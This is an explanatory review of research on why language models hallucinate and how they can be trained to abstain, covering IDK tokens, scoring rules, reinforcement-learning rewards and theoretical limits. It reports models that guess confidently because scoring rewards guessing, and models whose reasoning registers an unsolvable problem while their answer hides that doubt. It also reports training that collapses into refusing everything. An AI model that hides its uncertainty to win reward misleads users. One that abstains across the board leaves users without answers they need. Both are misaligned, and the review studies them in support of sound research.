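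Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that favour an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. A small separate network that read these components made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own scores did, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it offers little evidence about cases such as a birthday that other people know but the model has not learned.

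Speech recognition and machine translation models are a closer parallel to the classifier, because they already have a token that ends the output and can therefore mean "nothing here". In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the input contains no recoverable message. The token's score was often a useful sign that the model should produce nothing, but the standard way of choosing tokens did not reliably use this signal. When the researchers raised the score, the models invented much less text, but raising it too far deleted real speech and cut legitimate translations short.

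### Adding an "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, built the option into the training objective. They added a new token, IDK, to a model's vocabulary and continued pretraining with a modified loss. Ordinary pretraining treats the actual next token as the only right answer. In their version, whenever the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves to IDK:

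target = (1 − λ) × actual token + λ × IDK

λ = Π × (1 − probability of the actual token / probability of the top token)

The constant Π, which they set to 1/2, caps the share of the target probability that can move to IDK. Suppose the text says "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.15. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.15/0.6), or 0.375, so the target is 62.5% "France" and 37.5% IDK. If "France" had been the top prediction, λ would have been zero, and an additional term in the loss would have penalised any probability on IDK.

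In any single example, the cap keeps the target for IDK no higher than the target for the actual token. IDK can still become the most likely prediction overall, because the actual token differs from one hard example to the next while IDK receives a share of the target in all of them.

The method needs no labelled questions. Cohen and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of general text. They then tested the model on five sets of factual questions rewritten as sentences to complete. The table gives percentages of all questions. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

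| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after | IDK after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 65.5 | 28.8 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 20.5 | 64.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

Averaged over the five tests, the model lost one correct answer for every six wrong answers it avoided. Cohen and colleagues describe this drop as small, which is fair for TriviaQA but not for PopQA, where the model lost 42% of its correct answers. Training on the same text with the ordinary objective changed little, so the new objective rather than the extra text produced the effect.

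A simpler method, however, did nearly as well on every test. It sampled several answers from the original model and accepted an answer only if more than half of the samples agreed in meaning. On TriviaQA, for example, it answered 52.5% of all questions correctly, and 68.5% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 52.0% and 72.5% with the IDK token. The original model's behaviour therefore already contained most of the information needed to decide when to abstain, and the new token mainly made it available without repeated sampling. Chow's rule, applied to the probability of the first token, was clearly worse, answering only 41.1% of questions correctly at a similar precision on TriviaQA.

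Without the cap and the penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. Even with them, the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters) lost much of their ability to predict text.

Another weakness of the formula is that λ measures how far the actual token's probability falls below that of the model's most probable token, which is not quite the same as uncertainty. In the earlier example of an unknown birthday, a calibrated model gives every date about the same probability. The correct date is then almost as probable as the top one, so λ is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing about using IDK, although this is the clearest case for it. Real models rarely spread their probability so evenly, which may be why the method works as well as it does.

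Many tokens are also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to facts, such as a choice between synonyms. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the objective to names and similar tokens. When they tested the model on summaries, they had to ignore IDK because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text.

### The same idea in fine-tuning

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that uses nearly the same loss in supervised fine-tuning, with a token called REJ. Fine-tuning normally pushes a model to reproduce every example answer, including answers whose facts it never learned. SEAL lets the model lower its loss on those answers by putting probability on REJ.

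In the main experiments the model never outputs REJ. The software follows eight candidate answers at once and penalises those in which REJ had a high probability during generation, in order to find a better answer rather than to abstain.

Huang and colleagues trained three models with 8, 7 and 12 billion parameters on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and tested them on four sets of short questions and two sets that call for long answers. SEAL beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six sets with every model. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.5% on TriviaQA and from 32.3% to 39.0% on PopQA.

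Much of this gain made up for losses caused by fine-tuning. In seven of the twelve comparisons on short questions, the SEAL model was still less accurate than the base model. The gap was larger for biographies, where Llama-3-8B averaged 29.3 correct claims per answer before fine-tuning, 13.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.7 with SEAL.

REJ was useful as a warning signal but far from complete. On 500 PopQA questions, half of which the base model could answer, REJ was among the three most likely next tokens for 77.8% of the questions the model could not answer, and its probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of those it could.

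In a separate test, the researchers let the model output REJ. When it did, the software discarded the unfinished answer and the model generated a refusal. This solves the "Her birthday is" problem because the model can abandon a sentence it has already begun. Raising the cap on REJ made the model refuse more of the questions it could not answer, but also made it somewhat less accurate on those it could.

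### Flagging an answer instead of withholding it

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) argues that a refusal token in the middle of an answer forces a trade-off between accuracy and refusal, so its method puts the token at the end. The researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model each training question five times. If all five answers were wrong, they appended an IDK token to the correct answer in the training data. The more often the model answered a question correctly, the more that question counted in training. Users of the finished model see an answer with or without the IDK flag, and can switch the flags off.

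Accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares the flags with those of R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts training questions into known and unknown. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and precision reported in the paper.

| Test | Method | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
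| HaluEval (general) | New method | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | New method | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | New method | 4% | 22% |

The new method produces far fewer needless flags, but largely because it flags fewer answers of every kind. On SciQ it left more than three quarters of the wrong answers unflagged. Its flags separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than the older method's, so it does more than change the threshold for flagging. But a user who assumed that unflagged answers were reliable would often be misled.

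Reinforcement learning can also teach the same signal. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert an "uncertain" marker while it reasons. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the model earns 7p − 2 points on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is below about 57%. This cutoff is a version of Chow's threshold set by the reward.

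Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still gave no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain probably came from formatting, because the share of responses with a final answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. The benefit looked larger in a separate analysis that sorted errors by type with a rough rule. In that analysis, factual errors without a marker fell from 48.5% to 4.3% of wrong answers.

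### Gates outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add software that blocks doubtful answers. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) tested such a gate on three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The gate averages three scores between 0 and 1: how far three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and how many of the answer's words appear in the documents supplied. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

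On 100 questions with no documents, the gate blocked between 98% and 100% of answers. An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient worked as well for the two newer models, but GPT-3.5-turbo followed it only 62% of the time. A gate can therefore enforce abstention on a model that follows instructions poorly. However, the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%.

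A second test had 50 questions, ten of which the supplied documents answered. The gate blocked none of those ten, while the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one. But when two documents contradicted each other, these models would pick one side and repeat it consistently, in words that appeared in the documents, and the gate let through 70% of these answers. The instruction prevented all of them. With both safeguards, the two models gave no unsupported answers but still abstained on the one answerable question.

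## The view that scoring rewards guessing

Assistants still guess, even though developers have several ways to make a model abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how tests are scored. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. Developers who use these scores to choose between models, training data and methods will therefore tend to favour guessing.

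### Why guessing is optimal

Suppose a grader gives each response either 1 or 0. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one other response gets 1. The test-taker does not know which response is right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about which response is right.

An abstention always scores 0, so to prove this, it is enough to find one response with an expected score above 0. Under this grading, a response's expected score is the probability that it is right. At least one of the plausible responses must be right, so their probabilities add up to at least 1. There are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above 0 and therefore a higher expected score than any abstention.

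A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gains an average of only 1/365 of a point by naming a date instead of abstaining. But a wrong guess loses no points, so these small gains add up over thousands of questions.

The proof assumes that every question has a right answer other than abstaining. If a test includes unanswerable questions and counts "I don't know" as right for them, guessing is no longer always best. One of the remedies below relies on this.

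The more familiar remedy is to take off points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule for classifiers that can reject an input, applied to an exam. The table shows what it means for a model that is 60% sure.

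| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, then subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t changes the scores to 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). An abstention credit of 0.75 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

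### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each cover a single test, SWE-bench with real programming problems and Humanity's Last Exam with expert-level questions. Of the ten different tests on these leaderboards, nine give no credit for abstaining.

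The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than giving an answer with errors. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations.

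The count is more informative for some tests than for others. IFEval, one of the nine, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, so there is often no fact to be unsure about. The larger HELM collection also contains tests that reward abstention. In one question from BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But these tests do not count towards the scores that HELM displays first.

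OpenAI argues that more hallucination tests will not help much, because developers already have such tests but hundreds of others reward guessing. It proposes changing how the main tests are scored.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that only correct answers earn credit.

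| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is almost four times as high. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's earlier figures differed somewhat but showed the same pattern, with GPT-5-mini at 22% right and 26% wrong, and o4-mini at 24% right and 75% wrong.

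With the instruction, GPT-5-mini almost stops abstaining and becomes the more accurate of the two. The share of questions it answers rises by about 62 percentage points, with right answers up about 6 points and wrong answers up about 56. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, only about one in eleven of the new answers was right, so most of its original abstentions were sensible.

### Stating the penalty in the question

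A question has an open rubric if it states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. Teachers have long penalised errors in exams, and researchers have done so in tests of models, but usually without telling the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose rewriting existing tests to include open rubrics, so that the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

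They tested whether this would change the incentive to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method, a consistency check, has a model generate two independent answers and then asks the same model whether they agree. If they do, the method returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

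Each question appeared without a rubric and then with four open rubrics, which offered credits for abstaining equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The rubric for a penalty of 0 included an instruction never to abstain, so in that case the method chose the better of the two answers instead. The table gives average scores for penalties of 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0, the score is accuracy.

| Model | Consistency check | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
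|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

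The difference between the first two columns of scores is the error rate. Without a rubric, the check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% of questions and Grok 4's from 47% to 15%, but it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the penalty. Claude Opus 4.5, which had left about a third of the questions unanswered, gained 9 points of accuracy when the rubric included an instruction to guess. But all four models still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high. Without the check, they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

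The case for open rubrics is weaker than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the check also raises every score in the column with a penalty of 1 and no rubric, so a hidden penalty would have been enough to encourage use of the check. Second, the improvement at a penalty of zero comes from a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. Open rubrics mainly add control, since they test whether a model adjusts to the stakes.

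No model in this experiment was trained on open rubrics. The results show that a different score would favour one method on one set of questions, but not that developers would respond to the new scores or that a model trained to do well on them would hallucinate less in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a rubric are closer to real conversations.

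### Rewards during training

Leaderboards can affect a model only through developers' choices, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores directly to update the model's parameters. If right-or-wrong scoring discourages abstention, the effect should therefore be easiest to see in reinforcement learning.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack a crucial detail, as when a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight, which the dose depends on. The main measure is how often a model abstains when it should. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones.

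Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. Both often invented the missing information. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that were absent from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not abstain.

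This comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning, because both models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on people's preferences mostly increased appropriate abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably right answers, reduced appropriate abstention. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The language model that judged whether a response was an abstention agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

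In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in which only the reward differed. One version gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a penalty of 1. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers.

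| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | abstention scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | right or wrong | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | abstention scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

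The right-or-wrong reward made both models more accurate but also made them hallucinate more. The other reward cut Llama's errors by more than half, while its accuracy fell about one percentage point below the untrained model's and Qwen's fell four points. This is the clearest evidence that scoring alone can remove or restore abstention.

This happens because the training method favours answers that score above the average for their group of samples. Under the right-or-wrong reward, wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, so a group that contains only these changes nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions are below average and become less likely. Training can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely. If an abstention scores 0 instead, it is above average in a group of wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain on questions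 it keeps getting wrong.

Scoring that doesn't check for one exact answer can also reward guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made incorrect claims 61.9% of the time in long answers. Training it with rewards from a general-purpose language-model judge raised that to 65.4%. A reward that penalised any incorrect content lowered the rate, and the model learned to abstain when uncertain.

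### Mixing in unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, also found that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward makes models abstain less often. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Afterwards, all four abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. On one of these, a set of word problems, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

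As a remedy, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some of the problems so that no answer exists, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and rewarded only "I don't know" as a response to them. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are typical of the three larger models.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
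|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | abstained | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions | abstained | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | right | 90% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | right | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, and needed about 30%. When half were unanswerable, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 98% of the unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 36% to 25%.

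The training contained only mathematics, which makes the result for factual questions look impressive, but all of those questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. The researchers measured accuracy only on mathematics, so it is unclear how well these models separate the factual questions they can answer from those they cannot.

The reward also leaves some of the incentive to guess in place, because "I don't know" still earns zero on an answerable problem, the same as a wrong answer. A model gains by abstaining only if the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's answer is to be right. This teaches the model to look for defective questions, which is not quite the same as recognising that it does not know a fact such as a person's birthday. It may also explain some of the lost accuracy, because a hard problem that the model would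 seldom solve can look defective. In a manual check of the training problems rewritten by o3-mini, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

### Penalising errors in training

Penalties deal with lack of knowledge more directly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate versions of a small model with different penalties for a wrong answer. On hard mathematics problems, the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and the rest right. With a penalty of 1, it got 6.25% wrong and 87.6% right, losing about one right answer for every five errors it avoided. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong but abstained on 34% of the problems. Compared with no penalty, it lost about three right answers for every error it avoided, which may be worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

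Large penalties can also ruin training. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 10 at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, then recovered. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with a penalty of only 1. Early in training, when a model rarely gets a question right, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups all reinforce abstaining. Once every sampled answer is an abstention, all the scores are equal and nothing pushes the model back towards answering.

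Wei and colleagues used the same reward without a collapse, so these failures depend on the model, the questions and the training settings. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining and finds that moderate values considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

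### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A fixed penalty trains a model to take one level of risk. With open rubrics, the same model has to adjust its behaviour to the penalty given in each question. Mohamadi and colleagues doubt that instructions alone can achieve this. They told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and tested them on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time scores an average of −9.1 per question, while abstaining would score 0.

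By contrast, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA abstained more as the stakes rose, though not enough. Both the models and the questions were different, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Wording may matter too. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a prompt describing when a model should not answer, which may be easier to follow than a number.

Training on stated penalties also failed at first. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the wording that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, with a new random threshold for each question. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and too often when errors carried no penalty. They had more success when the model reported its confidence and a separate rule decided whether to show the answer.

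He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in the training method that subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions, which score 0. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer scores −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. After the adjustment, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer scores −9, so the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, and the adjusted scores are again +1 and −1. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these are rare.

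He and colleagues left out the division. Penalties at very high thresholds could then have dominated the training, so the team gradually scaled down all the scores at those thresholds, which does not change when answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. The new model, with 4 billion parameters, did respond to the threshold. On average over eight tests, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased its abstention rate from about 19% to about 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% it was supposed to reach.

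Most of the shortfall was on factual questions. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model's answers fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 37 percentage points, no better than after ordinary right-or-wrong training. The shortfall disappeared on competition mathematics. Better incentives did make the model abstain more on SimpleQA, which improved its score, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on factual questions more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less information for telling good answers from bad ones.

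### Doubts about benchmarks and users

OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that they influence which models and methods developers adopt, and nobody has tested this by comparing developers who use different scores. GPT-5-mini fits the theory poorly, since OpenAI released it although it abstained far more than o4-mini and had lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Leaderboards evidently do not force a developer to release a model that guesses. But benchmarks and training rewards are closely related in practice. Shi and colleagues trained on problems from mathematics competitions, which are also the source of many benchmark questions, and the usual reward grades answers the same way benchmarks do. The experiments on rewards therefore support the mechanism, but the influence of leaderboards on developers remains an inference.

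Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, are sceptical for a different reason. In their theory, a model learns a simplified picture of what earns a reward, such as one that does not distinguish approval from accuracy. Its own behaviour then produces feedback that seems to confirm this picture, so bad behaviour can persist even when the designer's rewards are sensible. They conclude that models behave safely only within narrow ranges of rewards, and that developers need to shape the model's beliefs as well. The collapse into constant abstention suggests that some rewards do work only within limits. But in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, changing the reward for abstention was enough to reduce errors greatly, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view.

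Users may also dislike abstention. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and people might well prefer an assistant that always gives an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues note that training on human preferences can treat abstention as unhelpful. In the Tülu 3 results, preference training mostly increased abstention, but on questions that nobody should answer outright. People may be less forgiving of abstention when they know that an answer exists. None of these studies measured whether users would keep using a model that abstained more.

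Even if users accept abstention in principle, someone has to decide how often a model should abstain when the question states no penalty for errors. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the differences. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts one point per error, which implies that a model should answer any question when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for a question about an elevator's capacity and possibly too high for a student who wants suggestions. Kalai and colleagues think that tests without a stated rubric could use penalties suited to each question, and so measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They acknowledge that assessing the harms is difficult.

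Software can also follow up on an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues had software ask the same model again whenever it abstained on a logic puzzle, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Asking again works when a new attempt at reasoning may succeed. If the model never learned the fact, the software would have to pass the question to a search engine or a person.

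## The view that the demands on a model cannot all be met

Better scoring would not end hallucination if people want things from a model that no model can provide together. For example, people may want an assistant to state only truths but also to respond on any topic they raise. Several papers try to prove that demands like these conflict. How much the proofs imply about real assistants depends largely on how each paper defines an error, and especially on whether it allows a model to answer "I don't know".

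### Generating valid text from an unknown language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string of its own, without being told whether it is valid. The generator succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if from some point on every string it outputs is new and belongs to the secret language.

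A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers instead of sentences. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, including the negative ones. Each of the others contains every whole number from a starting point upwards, which can be 0, −1, −2 and so on. Suppose the adversary has revealed 4, 0 and 7. The secret language might start at 0 or at −50, or have no starting point. But every candidate that contains 7 also contains 8, so the generator can safely output 8. If it always outputs one more than the largest number revealed so far, it never makes a mistake, although it never learns which language the adversary chose.

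Naming the secret language is much harder. E. Mark Gold (1967) and Dana Angluin (1980) showed that for most interesting lists of candidates, no method is guaranteed to settle on the right one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every list.

Choosing the first candidate on the list that fits the examples does not work, because a candidate that is too large always fits. If "all whole numbers" comes first and the secret language starts at −3, every example fits that candidate, and the generator may keep producing invalid numbers such as −10.

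Their method instead looks for what they call critical candidates, which fit all the examples so far and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate that also fits. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the one before. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier candidate that does not contain all of it lacks at least one valid string and drops out when the adversary reveals that string. From then on, every critical candidate further down the list lies inside the true language. At each step the generator examines one more candidate and draws a string from the last critical one it has found, so its output is eventually always valid.

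This method narrows the range of strings the generator produces. Early on, the generator may draw from a candidate language that is too large and produce invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later it may draw from thinner and thinner parts of the true language. They left open whether every method must lose range in this way.

### Validity against breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that most methods cannot achieve both validity and breadth. A model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but nobody would want it. A useful model also needs breadth, which the paper defines as the ability to produce every valid string that was not in the training data. A generator with both validity and breadth could produce all of those strings and no others.

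The whole-number example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose the adversary starts by revealing 0, 1, 2 and so on. The secret language may be the one that starts at 0, so at some point the generator's range must be exactly the unseen numbers from 0 upwards. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on until the range extends down to −1 and no further. Then it reveals −2, and so on forever. In the end the adversary has revealed every whole number, so the secret language was "all whole numbers", yet the generator's range repeatedly left out infinitely many of them. Including them earlier would not have helped, because the generator would then have been wrong if the language had started at 0. More examples do not resolve this, because at every stage they fit both the language that starts at the lowest number revealed so far and the language of all whole numbers.

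The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers every list of candidates for which Gold and Angluin's results rule out naming the language, but it uses random samples instead of an adversary. If a generator had both validity and breadth, one could check which strings it could produce and use the answers to work out the true language, which is impossible for these lists. The argument needs a way to do this check, and one exists for any system that produces one token at a time, even if it also uses tools such as a code interpreter. Charikar and Pabbaraju, in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), found a list for which no generator of any kind succeeds, and later work, including *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), extends the impossibility to many more lists.

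These demands are strict. A single false sentence in the model's range violates validity, however improbable the sentence is. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so an ordinary language model gives every string some probability. If it samples from those probabilities unchanged, it has complete breadth and cannot be perfectly valid, but nearly all of its output could still be true. The theorem does not establish a minimum error rate. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much of the true language a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate. They also report that Kleinberg and Wei have since designed a method that eventually makes no errors and still covers a substantial part of the language.

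An assistant also does not need breadth in this sense, because it has to give only one good answer to each question, not be able to produce every true sentence. But the user chooses the topic, so the model cannot limit its output to strings known to be safe.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages made up of the letters a and b. In both, every string that begins with a is valid. In one language, a string that begins with b is valid only if its length is odd, and in the other only if its length is even. If all the samples so far begin with a and the user asks for a string that begins with b, the generator can only guess which lengths are valid. The first sample that begins with b will show which language is the right one, but nobody can say in advance how many samples that will take. A chatbot is in much the same position when its training text barely covers the topic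 of a question, except that it can say "I don't know".

### Why negative examples change the result

If the adversary goes through all the whole numbers and labels each one valid or invalid, the generator can use the simple method that failed before, picking the first candidate on the list that fits. If the secret language starts at −3, labeling −4 invalid rules out the language of all whole numbers and every candidate that starts below −3, and labeling −3 valid rules out every candidate that starts higher. Only the right candidate is left, and the generator can use its full range.

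Gold showed that this works for any countable list. Each wrong candidate listed before the true one differs from it on some string, and the label on that string eventually appears and rules the candidate out. Without negative examples, nothing rules out a candidate that contains the true language plus extra strings.

Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of feedback in post-training. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that every string eventually receives a label, and graders see only a tiny share of possible answers. Labels also help much less when they do not generalise. If a grader marks one person's invented birthday as false, the model learns little about anyone else's. Negative examples therefore make it possible in principle to have both validity and breadth, but the model still has too little information about arbitrary facts.

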